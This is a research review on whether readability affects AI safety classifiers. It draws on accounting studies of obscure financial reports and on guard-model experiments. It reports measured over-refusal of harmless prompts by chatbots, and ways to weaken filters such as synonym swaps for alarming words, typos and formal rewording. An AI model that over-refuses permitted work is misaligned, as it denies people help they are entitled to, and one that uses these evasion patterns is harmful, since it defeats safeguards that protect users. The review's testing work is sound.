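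File size is also a flawed measure of readability, because a company with more going on will file a longer report and be harder to value, however well it writes. In 2014 Loughran and McDonald thought this did not explain away their results, but by 2016 they had concluded that file size probably captures some of the company's overall complexity as well as readability. In their 2023 paper, they dropped the Fog index from their comparisons and measured the company's complexity directly. They started with a list of 374 words, such as "lawsuit", "leases" and "swaps", and used regression to pick the 53 that best predict audit fees, earnings surprises and volatility. These words describe what a company is involved in, so the two best-known critics of Fog have ended up measuring the difficulty of the subject instead of the wording.

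Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, identified numbers as a confounder in studies of the wording of reports. Researchers usually delete or ignore the numbers, but sentences that contain them tend to use plainer words. In 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles on subjects other than company earnings, sentences without numbers had an average Fog score almost 4 points higher than sentences with them. In articles about earnings, the gap was nearly 8 points. Siano and Wysocki think this is because quantities call for concise, factual wording. Part of the gap could also be mechanical, if a program counts "13.6" as one short word.

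Siano and Wysocki then repeated Li's analysis on 63,119 annual filings from 1994 to 2017. Less profitable companies again had higher Fog in the MD&A. When they controlled for the ratio of numbers to words, this link became much weaker, and in some versions it was no longer significant. It also lost significance in about 20,000 quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993. In those reports, more profitable companies quoted more numbers, and this link was just as strong after controlling for Fog. Much of the apparent link between profit and plain language may therefore be a link between profit and the use of numbers.

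That weakens the evidence on readability, but managers may still be hiding bad news. A manager who wants to obscure a bad year might start by leaving out the figures, and the vaguer sentences that replace them would raise Fog. In that case, leaving out numbers is how the manager hides the bad news, so controlling for them removes the effect Li was looking for. Siano and Wysocki acknowledge that numbers and wording could both result from the same unobserved aims.

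Nobody in these disputes had asked people whether the reports were clear until El-Haj, Rayson and colleagues (2019) did so in a small study, *In Search of Meaning*. They took 30 UK annual reports that had won awards for good reporting and matched each with a report from a similar company that had not won. They then asked 37 academics and doctoral students to rate the reports for clarity, without telling them which had won. The winners averaged 3.5 out of 5 and the others 3.1, a statistically significant difference. Their Fog scores were nearly the same, at 20.6 for the winners and 20.9 for the others.

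El-Haj and colleagues call the exercise illustrative and note that the raters often disagreed. With only 30 pairs, a gap in Fog would have to be around 0.6 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the differences Li reported between companies with good and bad earnings are much smaller. The exercise does show that readers can notice a gap in quality without there being a noticeable gap in Fog.

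### How investors and analysts respond

Observational studies can't easily separate a report's wording from the company behind it, but an experiment can. H. Scott Asay, W. Brooke Elliott and Kristina Rennekamp recruited 203 people online and had them play the part of investors considering a fictional sporting-goods company. The American Accounting Association's *More than helpful to investors, presenting financial results readably pays off* (2017) describes the study. Everyone received a press release with the same mixed results. Half got a version with short sentences, active verbs and descriptive headings, and the other half got a less readable one. Participants could also look at three outside opinions of the company, which were either all positive or all negative. They then rated the company's value from 1 to 11:

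| | Positive outside opinions | Negative outside opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Readable release | 6.90 | 6.80 |
| Less readable release | 6.91 | 6.10 |

The outside opinions made almost no difference to the rating when the release was readable, but negative opinions lowered it by 0.8 when the release was harder to read. Participants felt less comfortable judging the company from the harder text and gave more weight to the outside opinions. Among the 75 who looked at none of those opinions, those with the harder text also rated the company lower. Obscure writing therefore hurt the company in this study, at least when the outside opinions were negative or went unread. But clear writing may lead investors to rely too heavily on the company's own account.

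The participants had taken about one accounting course each, so professionals might react differently. The two releases differed in headings and layout as well as wording, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of complex sentences. Asay thinks most poor readability comes less from deliberate obfuscation than from the difficulty of writing clearly, especially about disappointing results.

Analysts have reasons both to follow and to avoid a company that writes obscurely. Lehavy, Li and Merkley studied more than 33,700 observations of annual filings from 1995 to 2006. In a University of Michigan article, one of the researchers explains that unclear filings increase demand for analysts' help but also make their work more expensive and their forecasts potentially less accurate. The study found that companies with higher Fog scores attracted more analysts. Siano and Wysocki reproduced the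 result, but each extra Fog point was associated with only 0.06 more analysts, and the link disappeared once they accounted for numbers.

### Machines that read and write reports

Programs that count words make mistakes that an investor would not. El-Haj and colleagues give the example of "net loss decreased", which is good news but contains two words that a program would count as negative. They also cite Loughran and McDonald's finding that almost three-quarters of the words on a widely used list of negative words are not normally negative in finance. "Liability", for example, is a routine heading on a balance sheet. Machine reading can still be useful. According to El-Haj and colleagues, researchers have found that the wording and figures in reports together predict fraud better than the figures alone, and the SEC has invested heavily in software that measures topic and tone in filings.

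*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) presents evidence that the language of earnings calls contains information about companies' underlying condition, and that analysts use it when they form their expectations. This fits the finding of Bushee and colleagues that managers' complex talk is partly informative. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) records sentence length, long words, tables and the density of numbers in 1,376 filings by 173 companies around the introduction of machine-readable tags. It does not call these measures "cognitive load", because word count measures the amount of information and sentence length is only a rough guide to syntax, so neither directly measures the reader's effort.

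Companies can now have language models draft their reports, which may also distort the scores. If the models lengthen words and shorten sentences, as they did with the abstracts that Lin and colleagues studied, a company's Fog score may depend more on its drafting software than on its results. The split into information and obfuscation could also become less reliable, because if managers read out model-polished text while analysts speak unaided, the difference between them no longer measures only the managers' choices.

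### From investors to classifiers

Someone trying to get a harmful request past a safety classifier may have an incentive to make it hard to read, as a manager with bad news does. The accounting research is useful here mainly as a reason not to assume that this incentive explains most dense text. A toxicologist's question may be full of technical terms because the subject requires them, just as a retailer's report can be long because it has to cover the closure of 40 shops.

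The most useful method to borrow is that of Bushee and colleagues, who compared managers' wording with that of people discussing the same subject who had no reason to obscure it. A tester could adapt this to prompts. The work on numbers is also relevant, because a request for exact quantities and temperatures may score as easier to read than a vague one and may also be more dangerous. A tester who ignored this could find that a classifier catches more of the easier-to-read requests and credit the plain wording, when the classifier was responding to the detail.

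The comparison is limited because investors have more options than a guard model. An investor who can't follow a report can consult an analyst, wait for the news coverage or buy a different share. They can also treat the obscurity itself as a bad sign, as the sophisticated investors do in Aghamolla and Smith's model. A guard model usually has to label a text from the text alone. Markets also pool many people's judgments, so a few skilled readers may be enough to move the price even if everyone else is confused. When a guard misses a harmful prompt, there may be no better reader to correct the mistake.

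Accounting studies also measure different outcomes from classifier studies. They look at share returns, liquidity and the number of analysts, none of which has a correct value. A 12% drop in liquidity doesn't show that investors misread the text, since they may have understood that the company was withholding information. A test of classifier accuracy compares the classifier's labels with the correct ones, so it needs texts whose harmfulness is already known.

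Filings also cover a narrow range of difficulty. The middle half of the annual reports in Li's study span less than two Fog points, all at a level classed as unreadable. The plain and pompous versions of the warning about a shop's rent are more than 20 points apart. Even a perfect study of annual reports would compare very dense prose with slightly denser prose. The reports also run to some 23,000 words, while many of the prompts that a guard screens are a single sentence long.

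## Why might safety systems do worse on difficult text?

A safety system might miss more harm in dense prose than in plain prose for several reasons. It may have learned to rely on alarming words, which formal writing often replaces with milder ones. It may have learned that polished text is usually harmless. Its training data may contain few harmful examples in complex prose, or the system may misinterpret the text. These causes can occur together, but each should produce different errors and needs a different remedy.

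### Reliance on alarming words

Training adjusts a model in whatever way reduces its errors fastest. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a paper on defence training for AI agents, describes datasets where phrases like "override system" are common in attacks and rare in harmless text. A model can label most of these examples correctly by detecting such phrases, so training does little to teach it what makes an instruction a threat. Researchers call relying on this kind of cue a shortcut.

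Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a chatbot through safety training by reinforcement learning in *DeShortcut-Align*. In the first 40 steps, its safe behaviour came to depend on the fixed template around each prompt. Over the next 60 steps, that dependence weakened, but the chatbot refused more and more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it was now reacting to sensitive words. Its reward was already close to the maximum by then, so further training did little to teach it to judge intent.

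Safety tests can hide this weakness if they use the same words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked at the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. They found that words with obviously bad connotations, such as "steal", and phrases like "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught" were unusually common. They argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely use such revealing language, although word counts alone can't show how real harmful requests are phrased.

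Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are also near-copies of each other. Over 45% have a near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A guard could therefore score well on AdvBench by recognising a few phrasings. HarmBench is less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at the 0.85 threshold.

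Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much single words matter to eight chatbots. They took 321 harmful prompts that one of the chatbots, Qwen3.5-4B, refused 39% of the time on average, and inserted one unrelated harm word into each. Refusals rose by 32 percentage points when the word was at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. They then tried several changes on all eight models:

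| Change to the prompt | Type of prompt | Effect on refusals, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated harm word at the end | Harmful, but previously answered | Up 10 to 49 points |
| Replace one influential word with a harmless-sounding synonym | Harmless, but previously refused | Down 3 to 28 points |
| Replace a word with little influence | Harmless, but previously refused | At most 2 points either way |
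| Replace the most alarming word with a harmless-sounding synonym | Harmful, and previously refused | Down 8 to 23 points |

The last result is the most relevant, because a formal rewrite may make the same kind of substitution. But a quarter of the harmful prompts contained words, such as "bomb", that had no harmless-sounding synonym. In the rest, substitution raised the harmfulness of the responses by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the prompts that were no longer refused still did not get harmful answers.

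Zhang and colleagues also appended each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts and measured how far it pushed Qwen3.5-4B's internal state towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime pushed it furthest, while words for literary styles, such as "poetic", pushed it away from refusal. Words that the researchers picked to sound educational or professional did not lower refusals. This is weak evidence against the idea that a formal tone makes a model less likely to refuse, since adding one word doesn't make a text formal. The study did not measure readability and covered only English prompts and models of up to 27 billion parameters.

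If safety systems do worse on difficult text because they rely on alarming words, their accuracy should depend on vocabulary rather than sentence structure. "By what means might one steal a motor vehicle?" is harder to read than "How do I steal a car?", but it still contains "steal". "How do I take a car that isn't mine?" is easy to read and leaves the word out. A system that relies on "steal" would be more likely to miss this easy version.

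Guard models, too, can have shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines one where a guard treats a refusal phrase in a response as a sign of safety. It isolates this shortcut by changing the phrase while keeping the harmful content fixed.

The newest chatbots seem less sensitive to alarming words, at least on older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refuse 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts in XSTest. The same models refuse 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts. Developers may have fixed the problem for familiar examples but not in general.

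### Readability learned as a cue

A classifier could also learn to use complexity itself as evidence. If most of the harmful examples in its training data are crude and most of the harmless ones are polished, it will be more likely to classify polished text as harmless.

Some older classifiers took readability scores as inputs. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) trained one on 24,802 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. Its inputs included each tweet's words, grammar and sentiment, along with two readability scores, Flesch–Kincaid grade and Flesch Reading Ease.

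Davidson and colleagues report that tweets with "higher readability scores" were more likely to be neither hateful nor offensive. They don't specify whether they mean grade level, which rises with difficulty, or Reading Ease, which falls. If they mean grade level, the classifier associated harder text with harmlessness, and elaborate hate speech would have been easier to miss. If they mean Reading Ease, the reverse is true. The study therefore shows that a classifier can use readability, but not which way the association ran.

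The scores also partly measured length, because the program treated every tweet as one sentence. With the same number of syllables per word, a 20-word tweet gets a grade 3.9 higher than a 10-word tweet. The classifier's errors had a clearer link to the presence of alarming words. It caught only 61% of the hate speech, and the hateful tweets it labelled harmless tended to contain no slurs or curses.

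A link between readability and a label can also come from how researchers collected the data. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) used Fog and three other readability scores to help identify Reddit users with depression. The comparison group were randomly chosen users, who often posted only a headline or a single word, while the users with depression were more likely to write about their problems at length. The scores helped separate the groups, but the researchers warned that this didn't show whether people with depression write more complex text.

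Modern guards read the text without a readability score, but they could still learn the association. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) tests a similar possibility in language models that judge a writer's opinion. It sorts texts into four bands of Flesch Reading Ease to see whether complexity affects what a model infers about the writer's skill. A safety model might likewise treat a fluent, technical request as coming from a professional.

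Whether a model learns this depends on what its harmless examples look like. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, list average Flesch–Kincaid grades for the prompts in several training sets:

| Training set | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 8.2 |
| Harmful requests (two sets) | 8.6 and 9.2 |
| Engineering questions | 12.0 |
| Legal questions | 13.7 |

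Readability would do little to help a model trained only on the ordinary and harmful prompts tell them apart, because their average grades differ by at most one, while individual prompts vary by about three grades or more. If the harmless training examples also included many engineering and legal questions, complexity would become a useful sign of harmlessness. The grades are rough, though, because the prompts are short.

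*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) sets out three checks for a suspected shortcut. Applied to text complexity, they would test whether complexity predicts the labels in a dataset, whether it correlates with the guard's verdicts, and whether changing only the complexity changes those verdicts. The first two checks can't prove that a guard relies on complexity, because complex texts may really be harmful less often. The third check can show this if the edits leave everything relevant to safety unchanged.

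### Few complex harmful examples in training

Even if a model learns no false rule, its training data may contain no harmful content written in complex prose. Figures from Pandey and colleagues suggest that such examples are scarce. If grades in the two harmful sets follow a bell curve, only about 7% to 9% of those prompts reach the average grade of the legal questions.

If gaps in training data are a cause, guards should make errors in the fields and styles that the data leaves out. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this for finance, medicine and law. One of its harmful prompts is "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is about hiding risk. A guard trained only on the everyday meaning could easily miss this. A readability formula could also miss the difficulty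 of the sentence, which has a Fog index of about 8 because the difficult word is short.

Choi and colleagues trained a guard on 56,653 examples, 19,907 of them from the three specialist fields. When they retrained it without the specialist examples, its F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on specialist prompts, but its average F1 on public tests fell only from 85.7 to 85.1. The smaller training set doesn't explain the difference, because removing an even larger group of general examples left the specialist score at 93.4.

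This is good evidence that coverage matters, though the same process generated the specialist prompts for training and testing, so the guard may partly have learned their style. The gap was much smaller for responses, where removing the specialist examples lowered F1 from 92.7 to 92.0, perhaps because harm that is only implied in a prompt can be explicit in the response.

Not all guards struggle with specialist language. WildGuard's F1 was 84.4 on the specialist prompts, almost the same as its average of 84.2 on the public tests, while Llama Guard 3's was 71.1 against 78.9. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which compares 19 guards across eight domains, found that two of IBM's Granite Guardian models did consistently well on human resources, finance and education, where the language is formal. The paper suggests that their training may have focused on business content. If so, a guard trained on enough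 formal language can classify it well.

### Limited comprehension

A safety classifier may misjudge difficult text because it can't follow it. Long dependencies or rare words could make it lose track of who is doing what to whom. If this is the cause, the classifier should also fail simple questions about the text that have nothing to do with safety. It should make more errors on both harmless and harmful text, and a larger model should make fewer errors of either kind.

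Large general models already handle much specialist language well. Choi and colleagues used three of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to label the prompts, and coworkers with banking experience then checked the labels on the financial ones. Agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts could see the existing labels, which may have raised agreement, but the models clearly handled most of the jargon correctly.

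Poor comprehension is therefore a more plausible problem for small guards than for leading chatbots. A small guard that misunderstands a dense request may let it through to a larger chatbot that understands it and can carry it out.

The effect of model size is hard to see in ordinary safety scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) found no steady trend with size among 26 models of up to 4 billion parameters. The automated judges rated many answers ambiguous, meaning neither harmful nor clearly safe, and did so more often when the prompts were complex.

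### Telling the causes apart

Research on other languages has faced the same problem of separating poor comprehension from other causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 model configurations, meaning models at particular settings. They estimated the chance that a model responds safely to a prompt in a particular language. In simplified notation:

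$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (A - D)}}, \qquad A = \theta + \delta, \qquad D = \beta + \gamma + \tau$$

*A* is the model's ability to respond safely and *D* is the difficulty of doing so. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much that changes in the language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
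- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

If α is 1, θ is 2 and the other parameters are zero, the model responds safely 88% of the time. In a language with a γ of 0.5, this falls to 82% for every prompt. If one of those prompts also has a τ of 1.5, the rate for that prompt falls to 50%. To distinguish γ from τ, the researchers used as reference points 40 prompts whose difficulty barely changed between languages, and assumed that most values of τ were close to zero.

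Poor comprehension did not explain the main pattern. English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's chatbot Grok, although models presumably read English best. Misunderstanding prompts in less common languages could have made Grok seem safer in them, but only 2.2% of its responses showed incomprehension, while its failure rate was 6 to 9 points higher in English.

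Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few bad translations had large effects. One turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Rewriting a text in complex English could also remove its harmful meaning, and a tester would then wrongly count the guard's failure to flag it as an error.

A tester could apply the same equation to text complexity by replacing languages with levels of difficulty. Limited comprehension should produce a high γ, because hard wording would affect most prompts. It should also produce low values of δ for weaker models. Missing alarming words or gaps in training should produce a high τ for particular prompts. But the equation alone can't identify a cause. Zhang, Patel and colleagues also needed ratings from native speakers and the check for incomprehension.

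### Reasons to expect the opposite

Difficult wording could also make a safety system more cautious. Choi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and some other guards flagged harmful specialist prompts more often after the researchers disguised them, for example with a cipher. They suspect that the guards failed to detect the harm in the original prompts but reacted to the strange form of the disguised ones. Ciphers are much stranger than formal prose, so this shows only that unusual text can make a guard more likely to flag a prompt. In the word-level study of refusals, the researchers expected words about containment to reduce refusals, but adding them raised refusals by 7.5 points.

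Technical vocabulary can also make harm more obvious. The name of a nerve agent, for example, is a rare word that makes a text more difficult, but it is a clear warning sign. A model that recognizes the name may classify the complex version of a request more easily than a vague version in everyday words.

The table lists the errors that each mechanism would produce as text becomes more complex, and a check that could help to identify it.

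| Mechanism | Expected errors | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on alarming words | More missed harm only where the rewrite removes those words; false positives where harmless text contains them | Put one alarming word back and leave the rest of the text complex |
| Complexity learned as a sign of harmlessness | Recall and false-positive rate both fall | Change sentence structure but keep the key words |
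| Few complex harmful examples | Missed harm in the fields or styles that training left out | Retrain with examples from those fields or styles |
| Limited comprehension | More missed harm and more false positives, especially in small models | Ask the model neutral questions about the text |
| Suspicion of unusual wording | Recall and false-positive rate both rise | Rewrite harmless text in the same unusual style |

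## Do harmful-content detectors change their verdicts when text is simpler or harder?

Verdicts change with wording, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have tested directly whether they become less accurate as text gets harder. A direct test would compare a current guard model's errors on the same harmful and harmless texts written at several levels of readability. Researchers have instead counted how often classifiers change their answers when someone simplifies or rewords a text, or have sorted texts by complexity for tasks unrelated to safety.

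### Simplified text

*Simpler becomes Harder* (Anschütz, Mosca and Groh, 2024) is the largest experiment on simplification, though its models are now old. The researchers gave classifiers pairs of sentences, an original and a simpler version that a person had written or matched to it. Both versions should have the same topic and sentiment, so a consistent classifier should give them the same label. The researchers measured the share of pairs that got different labels.

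They tested 11 models on six collections of pairs in English, German and Italian. Ten of the models were small classifiers, each trained for one task, such as recognising a text's topic, sentiment or emotion, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The largest collection, Newsela, has about 61,000 samples from English news articles, which language experts rewrote at four levels of simplicity.

The label changed for around 20% of pairs on average, and for up to 50% on Newsela. Stronger simplification led to more changes, but the amount of editing correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with the number of classifiers that changed their label. In an Italian collection that recorded the type of each edit, changing single words altered at least as many labels as restructuring sentences did. GPT-3.5, tested on 1,000 sentences per level, was much more consistent than the small classifier at spotting fake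 news, but only slightly more consistent on the other tasks.

Some of the changes were minor. When the researchers ignored one-step shifts on the English sentiment classifier's five-point scale, its change rate fell by more than 20 percentage points. But having fewer labels didn't guarantee consistency. The English topic classifier had four labels and changed its answer more than 30% of the time, while the Italian one had ten and changed its answer 10% of the time.

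Only one of the 11 models was built to detect harmful content, a German classifier that labels comments as toxic or not. Its developers trained it on social media, and it was 78% accurate on its own benchmark. Anschütz and colleagues ran it on 2,095 German sentence pairs, mostly from online articles. They chart how often its verdict differed between the original and simplified versions but don't give the number. Its verdict changed more often for strong simplifications than for slight ones. Few of these sentences are likely to be toxic, so most of the changes were probably false alarms on one version of a harmless sentence. The study doesn't show whether that was usually the simplified version or the original.

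Anschütz and colleagues counted changed labels but did not check which labels were wrong, so none of their change rates can show whether accuracy rose or fell.

The experiment also didn't test rewording that kept the difficulty the same, so it can't show that simpler text caused the changed predictions. Some of those changes may have been correct, since simplified texts sometimes lose information or contain factual errors. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on too little simplified language. If so, these classifiers would be less accurate on easy text, which is the opposite of the hypothesis about safety systems.

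### Reworded text and guard models

Guard models also change their verdicts when someone rewords a text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which is mainly about training guards to be more consistent, tested six of them on natural paraphrases. It grouped texts by the guard's original score, treating scores between 0.25 and 0.75 as ambiguous. The table shows how often the verdict flipped.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
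|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The first column may overstate how often rewording makes guards miss harm that they had confidently detected. Some of the changed verdicts may be corrections, where the guard had first flagged a harmless text. Texts picked for their unusually high scores also tend to score lower when reworded, because the high scores were partly due to chance. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% may also mean that there were few texts in this group.

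In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) measured how often models gave wrong verdicts, not how often their verdicts changed. They gave 15 models 100 clearly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, first as written and then with one typing mistake in each keyword. When the mistakes were a mix of typical keyboard slips, the average share of harmful prompts that the models missed rose from 7% to 17%. For the larger Llama Guard 3, by far the most downloaded guardrail model at the time, it rose from 1% to 8%.

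The four Granite Guardian models missed no more than 2% of the misspelled harmful prompts but, unlike the other models, were often more likely to flag harmless prompts when those prompts contained typos. Granite Guardian's good recall may therefore come partly from a tendency to flag misspelled text, harmful or not.

The typos lowered recall without changing the meaning of the text, but complexity didn't cause the drop. A typo in a keyword barely affects a readability score, but it damages a word that a guard may rely on. The test is also small, so each harmful prompt changes recall by a full percentage point.

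The most recent and best-controlled study, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), found much smaller effects. It tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's next action, such as sending a payment, and block it if it looks unsafe. The test set had 1,220 actions, each labelled safe or unsafe, from 58 user requests.

The researchers reworded only the user's request and left the agent's actions, the information it had read and the labels unchanged. There were six English rewordings: one with typos, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one polite and verbose, one casual, and one written by a person. As a control, they also made a "placebo" version that changed only the spacing.

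OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo, so without this control the researchers would have mistaken a lot of noise for sensitivity to wording. After they subtracted each guard's noise, English rewording changed at most 1.4% of verdicts for general-purpose models. The largest figure for any guard was 3.5%, for ShieldAgent, a model built specifically to judge agents.

The only statistically significant drop in recall was 1.3 points, when gpt-oss-120b read terse requests. Some false-positive rates changed more. The polite, verbose style, probably the closest of the six to complex prose, lowered the false-positive rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0 points.

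These results are reassuring about everyday rewording, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not measure readability, and a polite request to book a hotel is still easy to read. More importantly, the request often has little effect on the verdict. When the researchers removed it, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answer in all 3,660 comparisons. A guard that judges by the agent's actions will seem unaffected by the request's wording, even if it would struggle with a dense description of those actions.

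*Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite chatbot responses in several styles, then had other models judge whether the responses were safe. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy, a formal news style had mixed effects, and a storytelling style made the judgments worse. The mixed results for the news style suggest that formality alone does not make harm harder to detect.

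The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding one sentence that left the content unchanged altered 8% to 20% of some safety judges' verdicts. These judges included a guard model already in use, though another guard model in use was immune.

### Accuracy on simple and complex text

Two studies outside AI safety compared accuracy at different levels of complexity. In *Examining the Robustness of Large Language Models across Language Complexity*, Zhang (2025) used 182 texts in which 79 middle-school students explained how they had solved maths problems. Researchers had labelled the texts for signs of certain learning strategies. An OpenAI model turned each text into 1,536 numbers, and a small neural network for each strategy learned to predict the label from those numbers.

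Zhang split the texts at the median of three complexity measures and compared the detectors' AUC (area under the curve) in the two halves. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen text with the label a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures only how well the detector tells the two kinds of text apart.

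The table gives the results for sentence structure and cohesion.

| What the detector looks for | Complex syntax | Simple syntax | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the numbers in the problem | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| Details of the problem's setting | 0.851 | 0.739 | 0.813 | 0.652 |
| A numerical estimate with no plan | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.707 |
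| Converting information into another form | 0.683 | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.706 |

When syntax was complex, detection was better for details about the setting (0.851 against 0.739) but worse for converted information (0.683 against 0.815). Zhang's explanation is that students who convert information usually write an equation, and the words around an equation tend to be simple. The detector may work best on the kind of sentence where this strategy usually appears. A guard could show a similar pattern if, for example, most of the fraud in its training data was in formal letters and most of the threats were in short messages.

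The third measure was vocabulary variety. All four detectors did slightly better on texts that scored higher on it, by 0.04 to 0.09, which Zhang treats as comparable performance. Zhang interprets a high score as more variety, but it is unclear which texts had the more varied vocabulary, because the formula in the paper can't produce a positive number and the reported scores run from 0 to 0.34.

All of these differences could be due to chance. Each half contained about 91 texts, and if a third of those had the label, a gap in AUC would need to be around 0.15 to stand out from random variation. Only one of the 12 gaps is larger, and one such gap isn't surprising among 12 comparisons.

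*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* uses a measure much closer to what a safety test needs. Five language models, including GPT-3.5, judged whether posts from a debating website and Twitter were for or against a topic or politician. The researchers compared each model's performance across four bands of Flesch Reading Ease. Their main fairness measure, equal opportunity, is the model's recall in one band minus its recall in the others.

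Here too, the direction of the effect depended on the label. Most of the models were less likely to detect opposition to marijuana when a post was easy to read. Mistral-7B's recall was up to 40 points lower on easy posts than on the rest. But all five models were less likely to detect opposition to Joe Biden when a post was very difficult to read. Complexity made little difference for posts about abortion.

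The researchers describe these results as stereotypes, such as an assumption that people who write simply support marijuana. Topic and wording could also contribute, because different people wrote the easy and difficult posts and made different arguments. The samples were also small, because only about 180 posts in the original collection opposed marijuana, and the researchers split these into four bands and then discarded some to balance the groups.

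The average gap in recall across topics and bands ranged from 7 points for Llama 3 to 20 points for Falcon. This average ignores the sign of each gap, so random variation alone would push it above zero. Still, the marijuana and Biden results suggest that an overall recall figure could mislead a safety tester. A guard might catch less fraud but more harassment as prose became denser, leaving its total recall almost unchanged.

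### A Bible passage rated toxic

Unusual prose can also cause false alarms. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove toxic material from a large collection of old books and newspapers before training language models on it. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, they report that an existing toxicity classifier built for modern web text gave a passage of biblical dietary laws a score of 0.99, close to the maximum.

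The passage uses words such as "thou" and "shalt", and Arnett and colleagues suggest that this archaic language may have caused the high score. Another possibility is that the classifier misread particular words. The passage forbids the reader to "seethe a kid in his mother's milk", which means boiling a young goat but could look like violence against a child. The same classifier also seemed to overreact to words like "fear" and "army" in harmless texts, and to heavy capitalization.

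Readability formulas would not describe this passage well either. Its Fog index is about 15, almost entirely because of long sentences divided by semicolons. Only one of its 110 words, "alien", has three syllables. A classifier could treat the passage as unusual because of its old-fashioned short words, which Fog counts as easy.

The example shows that a harmless text in a difficult style can get an extreme score. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Arnett and colleagues were illustrating problems with high-scoring texts. They also did not compare the passage with a modern version. The error is a false positive, and a classifier that tends to flag archaic prose might catch more of the harmful texts written that way.

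### How close anyone has come to a direct test

Recent safety studies contain most parts of a direct test, but in separate experiments. Shaik and colleagues calculated Flesch–Kincaid and Fog scores for safety prompts, but they tested small chatbots rather than detectors. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) also tests chatbots, examining whether ordinary formal Bengali weakens their safety.

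Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, commissioned and funded the work. The audit used texts suited to this question, with 1,179 harmful cases and 1,153 harmless ones, including harmless near-copies of harmful messages. On English text, the detector caught 88.6% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones.

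Tuzhykov broke down the results in several ways, but not by readability. Recall was 95.1% for messages from the person doing the harm and 63.6% for reports by third parties. It was 93.6% for overt harm and 88.2% for subtle harm. These gaps are large enough to distort a comparison of plain and complex text if, for example, the complex group contained more third-party reports. A subtle message also isn't necessarily harder to read, since a polite request to keep a secret can be very simple.

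Recall also varied with which model wrote the test cases. The detector caught 93.6% of the harmful cases by Claude, but only 19 of the 28 by Qwen. Writing style could explain the gap, but so could differences in what the two models wrote about, and 28 cases is a small sample. Tuzhykov released the texts, so someone could score them for readability and check whether the missed cases were harder to read. That would be a useful first test, but it couldn't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of speaker, type of harm or length.

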